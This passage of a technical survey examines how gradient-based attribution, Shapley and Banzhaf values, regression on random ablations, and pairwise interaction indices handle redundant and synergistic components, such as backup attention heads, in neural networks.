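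In the S-shaped example, if both components' outputs grow steadily along the path, five steps give each component a score of 4.40. With many steps the scores approach 4.76, so together they account for the full joint drop of 9.52. Path averaging can therefore reveal a redundant pair that has almost no gradient in the intact model. But it doesn't reveal that the pair is redundant. Let $p$ and $b$ run from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), and compare three ways of reaching 10 points:

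| Arrangement | $Y$ | Intact gradient score for each | Path average for each | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $5p + 5b$ | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both needed | $10pb$ | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Either enough | $10(p + b - pb)$ | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The path average divides the joint effect sensibly in all three cases, but it gives the same scores in each. The gradients at the intact network differ between cases, and here they equal the effects of ablating each component alone.

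In a real network, the scores may not add up to the joint effect. One reason is that EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the sender's output, as if that output changed at a constant rate along the path. Another is that connections in successive layers can receive credit for the same signal. A sender with the same output on both prompts also scores zero, whatever the gradients are. This would happen to a backup component that is inactive on the clean prompt because the primary component has already performed the task, and inactive on the corrupted prompt because there is no task to perform.

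Hanna and colleagues tested edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including indirect object identification (IOI) and completing a date range with a later year. EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching (EAP) on every task, and more faithful on several. Circuits built from actual patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. Both gradient methods recovered most of the components in circuits that researchers had found by hand, so agreement with a known circuit did not guarantee faithfulness.

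### Changing the backward pass

The softmax can hide redundancy even when attention isn't saturated. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head splits its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information and gives none to a third that carries no information. Removing either of the first two attention scores moves its weight to the other position, so the output stays the same. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the information is lost.

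Let $a_j$ be the attention score for position $j$, $s_j$ its weight after the softmax and $g_j$ the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k) .$$

Raising the score of position $j$ takes weight from all the other positions, so it helps only if position $j$ is more useful than they are. When the positions with large weights are equally useful, every large term in the sum is zero. Earlier components that supply the keys for those positions then receive almost no credit. Recomputing the softmax for one key at a time, as AtP\* does, would not help, because removing either score actually has no effect.

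Edin and colleagues therefore tried to estimate joint effects. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

The first change is to recompute the softmax with the attention scores divided by a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. Suppose the scores are 4, 4 and 0, and only the first two positions carry the information. The gradient for the first score depends on the product of the first and third weights. The higher temperature raises this product from 0.0045 to 0.030, so the first position receives more credit. Edin and colleagues chose this change by experiment, and it doesn't calculate the effect of any particular joint ablation.

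GIM also treats the normalisation factors as constants, which removes the rescaling that partly hides an ablated component. The third change halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If $y = (4x)(5x)$ and $x = 3$, setting $x$ to zero lowers $y$ by 180. The gradient is 120, so attribution patching predicts a drop of $120 \times 3 = 360$. It counts the full effect once through each factor, just as both inputs of an AND gate can each get all the credit. Halving gives the right answer here but is a crude correction when a component affects one factor more than the other.

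Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using 11 pairings of a task with a model of up to 8 billion parameters. One of the benchmark's measures is a circuit's average faithfulness over a range of sizes (higher is better). Another is how far faithfulness is from 1 (lower is better).

| Method | Average faithfulness | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.27 | 0.75 |
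| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful components can outperform the intact model. The first measure rewards this, while the second ignores the sign of each component's score. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from separating helpful components from harmful ones. They also object to the second measure because it penalises methods that find harmful components. The results don't establish that GIM is better at finding redundant components.

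A further test makes it less likely that the method succeeds mainly because of its softmax change, which was designed for redundant attention. The researchers removed each of the three changes in turn, scored input tokens, and measured how far the model's output fell as they deleted the highest-ranked ones. On one question-answering dataset with Llama 3.2 1B, the method scored 0.69 with all three changes, 0.36 without the frozen normalisation, 0.45 without the halving and 0.68 without the softmax change. Removing the softmax change usually lowered the score least on other datasets and models too.

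Edin and colleagues also ask whether a gradient should estimate joint effects. If an intervention would change only one of two redundant attention scores, a near-zero estimate is correct. GIM assumes that interventions always change all the redundant scores, an assumption they call naive.

### Redundant components with large gradients

Redundancy doesn't always produce a small gradient. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained four-layer transformers with four heads per layer to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer ones. Ye ranked the 16 heads and four MLPs by gradient size and by how much accuracy fell when each was mean-ablated. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversal over nine training runs with different random seeds. For sorting, it averaged 0.27 over ten runs and was −0.18 in one of them.

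In the sorting models, the gradient ranking overvalued heads in the second layer and undervalued heads in the last. Ablating the overvalued components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points, which Ye describes as 14 times what the individual results predict. However, 3.1 points is the average effect of ablating one component, not the sum for the group. Ye counts 35 overvalued heads across the ten models. If each joint ablation removed three or four of them, the individual effects would add up to about 11 points, and the joint effect would be about four times that.

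The excess also varies greatly. In one model, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14, so the joint effect was smaller than the sum. In two others, joint ablation reduced accuracy from over 70% to zero. An answer counts as accurate only if the whole sequence is right, so this measure, like a count of changed answers, can't distinguish compensation from small losses that add up. Ye did not measure whether the remaining components changed their outputs.

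These gradients also differ from attribution patching scores, because Ye measured how sensitive the loss was to each component's weights and did not multiply by the change in the component's activation. The gradients were more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last, so a component's layer may explain part of its rank. The experiment is good reason to be cautious about deleting components based on gradient size, but it used tiny models trained on synthetic tasks, and Ye leaves open whether the pattern holds in language models.

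### What the slope leaves out

For two components that don't feed into each other, the change in $Y$ from patching both is

$$\Delta Y = g_1 \cdot \delta_1 + g_2 \cdot \delta_2 + \tfrac12\,\delta_1^{\top} H_{11}\delta_1 + \tfrac12\,\delta_2^{\top} H_{22}\delta_2 + \delta_1^{\top} H_{12}\delta_2 + \dots$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change in component $i$'s activation, $g_i$ is the gradient, and the matrices $H$ contain second derivatives. These second derivatives also govern the interaction inside a single patching score. Attribution patching gives the first two terms (with the sign reversed, since it estimates a drop). The next two correct each component's estimate for curvature. The last term shown is the first interaction term. For the pair in which either component is enough, the first four terms are zero and the last is −10, which is the entire effect.

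Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, added the curvature correction for each component. They found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network after the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the activation function made the estimates worse. Applying their network-level correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. They also used the ratio of the correction's size to the original estimate's size as a warning sign. A ratio near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate completely.

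Zhang and Wang leave out the terms for pairs, whose number grows with the square of the number of components. They point out that a ranking of single effects doesn't need these terms. But without them, even a perfectly corrected score would be zero for each member of the redundant pair.

More measurements of the same kind can't solve this. Suppose the model's score is 10 times the larger of $p$ and $b$, with $p$ at 1 and $b$ at 0.5, and another component $n$, also at 0.5, has no effect. In the intact model, $b$ and $n$ have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect. If $p is removed, $b$ adds 5 points and $n$ still adds nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that, in general, no attribution score based on these three measurements can separate a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In GPT-2 small, where the backups are partly active, such attribution scores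 were still only modestly better than chance at finding them.

First-order scores are good enough for the narrower job of shortlisting components with large individual effects. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching located these components with far less computation than the alternatives they tried, and that it worked only somewhat less well on pairs of unrelated texts. They recommend it for heads and neurons but are less confident about whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and curvature matters more. Real patching can then remove false positives from the shortlist.

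Kramár and colleagues look for components that the shortlist missed by patching random sets of components. They score each component by the average damage from sets that include it minus the average damage from sets that don't. They prove that interactions bias this score as an estimate of the component's effect alone. If each component is included with probability $q$ and there are no interactions larger than pairwise, the bias is $q$ times the sum of the component's pairwise interactions. This bias helps reveal redundant components. The toy backup B has no effect alone but an interaction of 8 with P, so its expected score is 0.8 when $q = 0.1$. If any one of three components is enough to prevent damage, patching one matters only when the set also includes the other two, and its expected score falls to 0.1.

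## Can Shapley values divide the credit?

The credit that random patching gives the backup B depends on how many components the experimenter patches at once. The Shapley value avoids the need to choose that number by averaging each component's contribution over every order in which the components could be switched on. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a reward among cooperating players.

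### How the division works

The players here are the components. The payoff $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the components in the coalition $S$ are active and the rest are ablated. It can be a logit difference, an accuracy or minus the loss. The empty coalition should have a payoff of zero, so researchers subtract the score of the fully ablated model, as *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) does for the attention heads of multilingual models. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

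$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

Each term is what $i$ adds to one coalition. The binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of each size, so every size gets the same total weight. For P and B there are only two orders:

| Order | P adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| P first | 10 | 0 |
| B first | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

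The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small gets 129% or 61% of the credit, depending on the order of ablation. The same averaging gives the circuit 95% and the other 118 heads the remaining 5%.

The Shapley value is the only division of credit that satisfies four axioms. First, the credits add up to the payoff of the whole model. Second, a component that adds nothing to any coalition gets no credit. Third, two components that are interchangeable in every coalition get the same credit. Fourth, if the payoff is the sum of two scores, each component's credit is the sum of its credits for those scores.

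Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, adapt Shapley's proof to neural networks. They first write the payoff as a sum of simple games, each of which pays a fixed amount when all the members of some group are active. Within such a game the members are interchangeable, so they must split the amount equally, and everyone else gets nothing. Adding up the games gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{c_R}{|R|},$$

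where $c_R$ is the amount for group $R$. These amounts are the Möbius terms that start with nothing active. In the toy model they are 10 for P, 8 for B and −8 for the pair, so P gets 10 − 4 = 6 and B gets 8 − 4 = 4. The Shapley value therefore doesn't remove interactions. It splits each one equally among the components involved.

Ablating P and B one at a time gives them credits of 2 and 0, which don't add up to 10. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that leave-one-out scores like these can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

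The last axiom implies that a component's credit for average performance over many prompts is the average of its credits for each prompt, so different groups can measure credits on their own data and combine the credits later. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that can't share patient records.

The axioms don't determine which payoff to use, however. Suppose one component adds 4 to the logit difference, another adds 2 and nothing else matters. With the logit difference as payoff, they get 67% and 33% of the credit. With minus the loss as payoff, they get 58% and 42%, because the loss curve flattens, so whichever component comes second adds little to the payoff. A claim that a mechanism accounts for some share of a behaviour is therefore incomplete without the scale used to measure the behaviour.

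### Copying or splitting a component

Copying a component also changes the credits. Suppose the network has two copies of P, either of which is enough for the full 10 points. Each copy gets 3.67 and B gets 2.67. B adds something only when it comes before both copies, which happens in a third of the orders instead of half. Together, the copies get more credit than the single P did, and B gets less, although the network performs no better.

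Splitting a component has the opposite effect. Suppose P consists of two heads that are useless without each other, and the researcher counts each head as a separate player. B then adds 8 points in every order where it comes before at least one of them.

| Players | Total for P | B |
|---|---|---|
| P and B | 6 | 4 |
| Two copies of P, and B | 7.33 | 2.67 |
| Two necessary parts of P, and B | 4.67 | 5.33 |

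The first and third rows describe the same network at different levels of detail, yet the primary mechanism gets most of the credit in one and less than half in the other. A researcher who divides a model into heads may therefore judge a mechanism differently from one who divides it into layers.

### From brain lesions to image filters

Neuroscientists face the same problem with lesions, since damage to one brain area may do little harm if another area takes over its work. In 2004, Alon Keinan and colleagues proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which treats brain areas or artificial neurons as players and performance after combinations of lesions as the payoff. They tried it on a computer model and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of the brain.

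Ghorbani and Zou applied Shapley values to large image classifiers. Their main test case was Inception-v3, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset. The players were its 17,216 filters, each of which scans the image for some pattern. They ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images. The payoff was the network's accuracy.

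The credit was concentrated in very few filters. Removing the ten with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters did not affect accuracy.

Ghorbani and Zou then compared Shapley values with other ways of finding filters that matter for a single category, such as zebras or dumbbells. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of the category more than removing those with the largest weights, the strongest responses or the largest single-ablation effects. They also tested neuron conductance, which is related to integrated gradients. Removing the top 20 filters for "carousel" by Shapley value lowered accuracy on that category to 8%, while removing the top 20 by conductance lowered it to 40%.

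Negative values were useful too. The researchers had trained SqueezeNet, a smaller network, to classify faces by gender. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised its accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

These experiments are good evidence that the method finds sets of filters with a large joint effect, which single ablations can miss. They provide little evidence about whether the shares are right, because any scores that ranked the filters in the same order would have done equally well.

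Ghorbani and Zou trained another SqueezeNet with dropout, which should encourage redundant filters. Its filters' Shapley values were closer to zero, as expected if redundant filters share credit. Removing the highest-ranked filters did less damage, though removing 30 filters could still ruin the network's performance.

### Estimating the values by sampling

Calculating Shapley values exactly for $n$ components requires measuring the payoff of every coalition, which takes $2^n$ measurements. This is manageable for the eleven name movers and backups of the IOI circuit, but not for all the heads of GPT-2 small.

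The usual way out is to sample. A Shapley value is an average over orders, so a researcher can draw some orders at random and average what each component adds. Ghorbani and Zou speed this up in a procedure they call Truncated Multi Armed Bandit Shapley:

1. Draw a random order of the filters and remove them one at a time from the intact network, recording the drop in accuracy at each step.
2. Stop once accuracy falls below a threshold at which the network no longer works, and record zero for all the remaining filters.
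3. Update each filter's average effect and a confidence interval around it.
4. Check which intervals still contain the 100th-largest average. Sample only those filters in the next round, and finish when there are none left.

The second step saves a lot of computation because Inception-v3 stops working once about 10% of its filters are randomly removed. The fourth step is the bandit part, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It avoids unnecessary measurements of filters that clearly belong inside or outside the top 100. In SqueezeNet it needed 8.7% as many samples as ordinary sampling, and the two methods' values had a rank correlation of 0.988. The calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines, about as long as neuron conductance.

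The confidence intervals come from a bound on the sampling error. After $t$ samples of a filter's effect, with an observed variance of $s^2$, the error is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{7R}{3} \cdot \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{t-1},$$

where $R$ is the range of possible effects, here 1. Suppose a filter's effect varies with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. After 10,000 samples, the bound at 90% confidence is 0.09 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a filter worth a whole point. But an accuracy of 74% divided among 17,216 filters comes to 0.004 points each, so the bound is more than 20 times the average filter's credit. Ghorbani and Zou think such bounds are pessimistic. Even so, sampling is much better suited to finding the few most important components than to giving every component a reliable share.

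### Regression on random ablations

Another approach is to ablate many random sets of components and fit a linear model to the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) do this with a method called COAR in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. For each input, they ablate random sets containing a fixed fraction of the components and record the margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong one. They then use linear regression to give each component a coefficient, so that the sum of the active components' coefficients predicts the margin as well as possible.

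They tested the coefficients on new random sets of components. In GPT-2, they treated 64,512 weight vectors as components and ran 200,000 ablations for each short story, each ablating 2.5% of the components. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.85 with the true results. For Phi-2, a later and larger language model, the correlation on yes/no questions was 0.66. In an image classifier with 22,720 filters, it was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of single ablations.

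A sum of fixed scores can thus predict a good deal about the effects of random damage despite the interactions in a network, but the scores may still miss redundancy. When each set contains 2.5% of the components, a given primary and its backup appear together in about one set in 1,600, or 125 of the 200,000. A linear model could get all of those cases wrong with almost no effect on its overall correlation. The predictions also become less accurate as the sets grow.

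To see the relation to the Shapley value, we can measure the average effect of removing one component when each of the others has been removed with probability $q$. This average is $2 + 8q$ for P and $8q$ for B.

| Chance that each other component is missing | P | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single ablation) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 (Banzhaf value) | 6 | 4 |
| 1 (each component on its own) | 10 | 8 |

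The Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value from the study of voting power, gives every coalition the same weight, which is equivalent to removing each component with probability $q = 1/2$. Other values of $q$ give weighted Banzhaf values. The Shapley value is the average of these values over all $q$ from 0 to 1. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) similarly describes the Shapley index for interactions as a centre of mass of weighted Banzhaf indexes.

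The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree for two components but not in general. Suppose any one of three components is enough for 10 points. Each then gets a Shapley value of 3.33 but a Banzhaf value of 2.5, because a component adds something in only one of four cases, when the other two are missing. Banzhaf values do not always add up to the total.

Both are solutions to regression problems. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that an unweighted linear regression on all coalitions gives the Banzhaf values, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) estimates them by running that regression on a sample. To obtain Shapley values, the regression must weight each coalition $S$ by

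$$\mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

a formula that *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) sets out. It must also force the coefficients to add up to the full payoff, a condition that *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) includes in its general version of the problem. The weights favour coalitions that are nearly full or nearly empty. With 144 heads, all the coalitions that lack just one head have 36 times as much total weight as all those that lack exactly half.

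COAR is close to a weighted Banzhaf value with a small $q$, so a dormant backup scores only slightly more than it would in single ablations. Its coefficients are also hard to interpret as shares of the credit. Since every set has the same size, adding the same amount to every coefficient and lowering the regression's constant term to match would leave every prediction unchanged. The measurements therefore determine the differences between components' contributions, but not what fraction of the whole each component deserves. This doesn't matter for Shah and colleagues' purpose, which was to predict the effects of ablations and choose useful ones. For instance, they ablated eight filters in an image classifier and lowered its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without affecting its overall accuracy.

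### Shapley values in language models

No one seems to have fully divided a generative language model's loss among its heads yet. Researchers have instead simplified the problem by changing the players, the payoff or the coalitions.

The closest work on attention heads is Fekete and Bjerva's (2024) *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*. They estimated Shapley values for all 144 heads of BERT and of RoBERTa, two older models that read a whole sentence at once. For each of 67 grammatical constructions, they divided among the heads the model's accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. Related constructions often relied on similar heads, and removing just the top 10 heads for a construction substantially reduced accuracy.

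To save time, Fekete and Bjerva skipped coalitions with fewer than half the heads and stopped sampling a head once they were 90% confident of whether its value was positive or negative. At that point, a head with an estimated value of 1 point could have a true value anywhere between 0 and 2. This is precise enough to sort helpful heads from harmful ones, but not to divide credit.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, come closest to dividing credit for the loss. Their players are whole layers, and their payoff is one divided by the perplexity, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so there are 4.3 billion coalitions. Sun and colleagues reduce these to 512 by switching layers on and off only within a window of five neighbours and keeping all other layers active. They then prune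 fewer weights from layers with higher Shapley values. When an existing pruning method removed 70% of the model's weights, perplexity rose from 5.7 to 18.4 with equal pruning in every layer and to 15.1 with their allocation.

The values helped with pruning, but they no longer divide the model's performance among its layers, because each window is a separate game with its own total. A backup more than two layers from its primary would also usually fall outside the window.

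*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a different payoff for heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama: the entropy of the positions each head attends to most, which measures how varied and unpredictable they are. This avoids ablation, but a head can have a varied attention pattern without helping the model predict anything. The method also keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs. If three components are redundant, so that any one of them is enough for 10 points, the single terms are 10 each and the pair terms are −10 each. Leaving out the triple term then gives every component a value of 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, the same value an irrelevant component would get.

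Expert pruning also changes the coalitions. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *SHAPE*, Zhang (2026) treats each selected combination as a coalition and uses how often the router chose it as the payoff. The router always selects the same number of experts, so Zhang cannot observe what happens with one fewer and instead estimates it from the number of observed combinations that contain the remaining experts. Zhang reports that three recent models kept competitive accuracy after losing 20% or 40% of their experts.

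Zhang states that the result isn't the exact Shapley value of a game over all subsets of experts. The method also doesn't measure the loss, so it can't show whether the model would still perform well without a particular expert. A frequently used expert may have a good substitute that the router rarely selects.

With few enough players, no such shortcuts are necessary. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide the importance of a single attention head among its query, its keys and its values, which are what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Each of the three can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, which gives only eight combinations. With $S_Q$ for the head's importance when only the query is clean, and so on, the query's share is

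$$\phi_Q = \tfrac13 (S_Q - S_\emptyset) + \tfrac16 (S_{QK} - S_K) + \tfrac16 (S_{QV} - S_V) + \tfrac13 (S_{QKV} - S_{KV}) .$$

In the IOI task, the query received most of the credit in the name movers, while the keys received most of it in the S-inhibition heads. The result for the name movers makes sense, since the S-inhibition heads influence where they attend. The result for the S-inhibition heads is harder to interpret, because Saurez and colleagues measure importance by how far a head's own output points towards the right answer, and these heads work mainly by influencing other heads.

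### Do broken models distort the average?

Most coalitions are models that nobody would run. Sun and colleagues call many of them meaningless, and give the example of an eight-layer model with only its first and last layers active. It is unclear why the behaviour of such a model should affect a layer's credit in the working model.

One reply is that networks too damaged to work often don't affect the result. If a network scores zero both with and without a component, the component adds zero. In Inception-v3, nearly all of a filter's credit comes from orders in which it is among the first tenth of filters removed, while the network still works. This is a reason to prefer Shapley values to Banzhaf values, which weight all coalitions equally. Almost all coalitions of the 17,216 filters lack about half of them, so a Banzhaf value would mostly compare networks that no longer work and would be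 close to zero for every filter.

The reply depends on the payoff, though. Accuracy can't fall much below chance, but the loss keeps changing after a model has stopped being useful. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, two crude prunings of LLaMA-7B produced useless models, with perplexities of about 48,000 and 31,000. The difference between them is about 5% of the distance from the worse one to the intact model if the payoff is minus the loss, but less than 0.01% if it is one divided by the perplexity. Dividing the loss would therefore assign a noticeable amount of credit for differences between broken models.

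Leaving out the damaged coalitions also affects how credit is divided. B's entire credit comes from the coalition without P, so a researcher who excluded that coalition as unrealistic would give B no credit, just as single ablations do. Which damaged models to include depends on which failures the researcher wants the credit to reflect, and the axioms don't determine that.

### The choice of replacement

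Every payoff also depends on what replaces an ablated component's output. Shah and colleagues stress that ablation doesn't truly remove a component, since it systematically shifts later activations away from their normal values. Their method still predicted ablation effects well when they scaled components down instead of setting them to zero. This shows that regression works for both kinds of ablation, but the two may still give a component different credit.

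The choice of replacement can decide whether a backup component gets any credit. If B responds only when a signal from P is missing, it may stay inactive after resample ablation, which can leave a similar signal in place. P then gets all 10 points, whereas zero ablation splits them 6 to 4. Both divisions satisfy the four axioms. The replacement also affects single ablations, but its effect on a Shapley value is harder to trace because the value combines many payoffs that all depend on it.

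### What the average hides

B contributes nothing in the intact model but still gets 4 points, because the axioms give a component zero only if it adds nothing to any coalition. This credit can be large in a real network. Gong and colleagues measured the effects of ablating the name movers (0.28), the backups (0.30) and both together (1.30). If each group is one player and the rest of the model stays active, these measurements give Shapley values of 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. The name movers, which researchers identified as the main mechanism, therefore get slightly less than half the credit.

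Like a gradient averaged along a path, a Shapley value can be the same whether components act independently, back each other up or depend on each other. The 5% share for the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit is the average of a helpful effect (39%) and a harmful one (−29%), so the small share doesn't mean that these heads hardly matter.

A defender of Shapley values can answer that any single number would lose this information, and that researchers can also publish the separate effects. For P, they would report the 2 and the 10 alongside the 6. With many components, they could report the average effect for each number of components removed, which the sampler has to measure anyway. These averages would show a backup's effect growing as more components are removed.

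A deeper criticism is that axioms about fairness may have little to do with causes. In a 2020 paper on Shapley values for a model's input features, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued that these values have mathematical problems that require causal reasoning to solve. Some of those problems are less serious for components. Input features tend to be correlated, so it is often unclear what to give a model in place of a missing one. But a researcher can set a component's output directly and observe the result, so each difference in the Shapley formula is the measured effect of a real intervention.

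But their average is not the effect of any intervention. An engineer who deleted P expecting to lose 6 points would be wrong whether or not B was still there.

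## Can a score for pairs separate redundancy from synergy?

Independent, redundant and mutually dependent components can all have the same Shapley values. A researcher can tell these arrangements apart by comparing what two components add together with what each adds alone:

| Arrangement | Each alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
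| Either enough | 10 | 10 | 5 | −10 |
| Both needed | 0 | 10 | 5 | +10 |

This pair score is computed by switching components on, so redundancy makes it negative and synergy makes it positive. The score for P and B is −8.

With more than two components, a pair's score can depend on its context, meaning the components already active when the pair is switched on. Suppose head A finds a name, and either of two later heads, C and D, can copy it to the output. Copying the name adds 10 points, whether one or both of them do it. When A is active, C and D can replace each other, so their pair score is −10. When A is ablated, neither has anything to copy, so their pair score is 0. A single number for the pair has to combine its scores from many contexts.

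### Three ways to average over contexts

For components $i$ and $j$ in the context $T$, the pair score is

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T) .$$

Three indices extend the Shapley value to pairs by taking a weighted average of $\delta_{ij}(T)$ over all contexts. If an index scores nothing larger than pairs, a context of $t$ components out of $n$ gets the weight

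$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Shapley interaction:}\quad & \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}, \\
\text{Shapley–Taylor:}\quad & \frac{2}{n}\binom{n-1}{t}^{-1}, \\
\text{Faith-Shap:}\quad & \frac{6\,(t+1)!\,(n-t-1)!}{(n+1)!} .
\end{aligned}$$

The Shapley interaction index gives each context size the same total weight. It equals the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always active minus the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always ablated. For P and B this is 2 − 10 = −8. The accompanying individual scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole payoff. Adding the pair scores therefore gives the wrong total, in this case 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 instead of 10.

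*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines scores that again add up to the total. The researcher first chooses the largest group size to score. Smaller groups get only their Möbius terms, and groups of the largest size also share all the interactions among more components. If the largest groups are pairs, P gets 10, B gets 8 and the pair gets −8, which add up to 10. The pair scores give the most weight to small contexts.

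Faith-Shap (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses regression to find the individual and pair scores whose sums best predict the payoff of every coalition. The regression uses the same weights that give Shapley values when there are no pair terms, and the scores must add up to the full payoff. Contexts of medium size count most in the pair scores. An interaction among three or more components affects both the individual and pair scores.

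Shapley's four axioms no longer determine a unique division once pairs receive scores too. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) sets out how each index is the only one that meets its own list of requirements, but the lists differ.

The choice of weights can change the sign of a pair's score. Tsai and colleagues imagine a task for eleven people that nobody can do alone. In a group of two or more, each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair lowers the total by 0.1 because the two may not cooperate. The pair score is 1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 in every larger group. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair +0.1, the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. Tsai and colleagues prefer −0.091 because it is close to the −0.1 found in most groups. But the 1.9 is more useful for judging whether a lone worker needs a partner.

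### Three inputs that matter only together

The XOR of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use it to argue that a single signed number is the wrong way to score a pair's interaction. They remove an input by replacing it with a random bit. If any input is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its average is 1/2 regardless of which others are kept. The average equals the true output only when all three inputs are kept.

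Suppose the true value is 1. With input 3 removed, the pair score for inputs 1 and 2 is 0, because all four payoffs are 1/2. With input 3 in place, the score is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2. The Shapley interaction index averages these two scores and gives 1/4. If the true value is 0, the index is −1/4, although the inputs combine in the same way.

The theorem of Aghilar and colleagues divides the indices into two families. Those in the first, including Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, return zero for every pair and so do not detect the three-way interaction. Those in the second, including the Shapley interaction index, return ±1/4, which makes the three-way interaction look like three pairwise ones.

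However, the formulas for Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give zero only if the index may also score the triple. For a true value of 1, they work out as follows:

| Index | Largest group scored | Each input | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | none |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | none |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | none |
| Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

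An index that extends to triples describes this function perfectly, so the failure comes from scoring only pairs. But in a real network, nobody knows in advance how large the groups need to be.

Aghilar and colleagues claim in their introduction that no scalar index can represent uniqueness, redundancy and synergy together. Their proof covers a list of named indices on one function, with random bits as replacements. In a remark on the theorem, they acknowledge that it is not a universal impossibility result, but they expect the same failure whenever all of the interaction lies in groups of three or more.

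Another, simpler cause of the misleading sign is that the indices score the output itself. If the payoff is instead minus the squared error, restoring the third input always improves it by 1/2, and the Shapley interaction index gives every pair +1/4 whatever the true value. An ablation study that measures performance, as most do, would therefore find synergy in all three pairs.

### The range of a component's gain

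Aghilar and colleagues propose reporting how much a component's contribution varies, in place of its average. They adapt Hi-Fi, a method that Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024) developed for measuring how much each variable helps to predict another. Hi-Fi trains a new predictor for every set of variables, whereas Aghilar and colleagues keep one trained model and replace the missing parts. With $G_i(T) = v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)$ for what component $i$ adds in the context $T$, the profile is

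$$U_i = \min_T G_i(T), \qquad R_i = G_i(\emptyset) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_T G_i(T) - G_i(\emptyset) .$$

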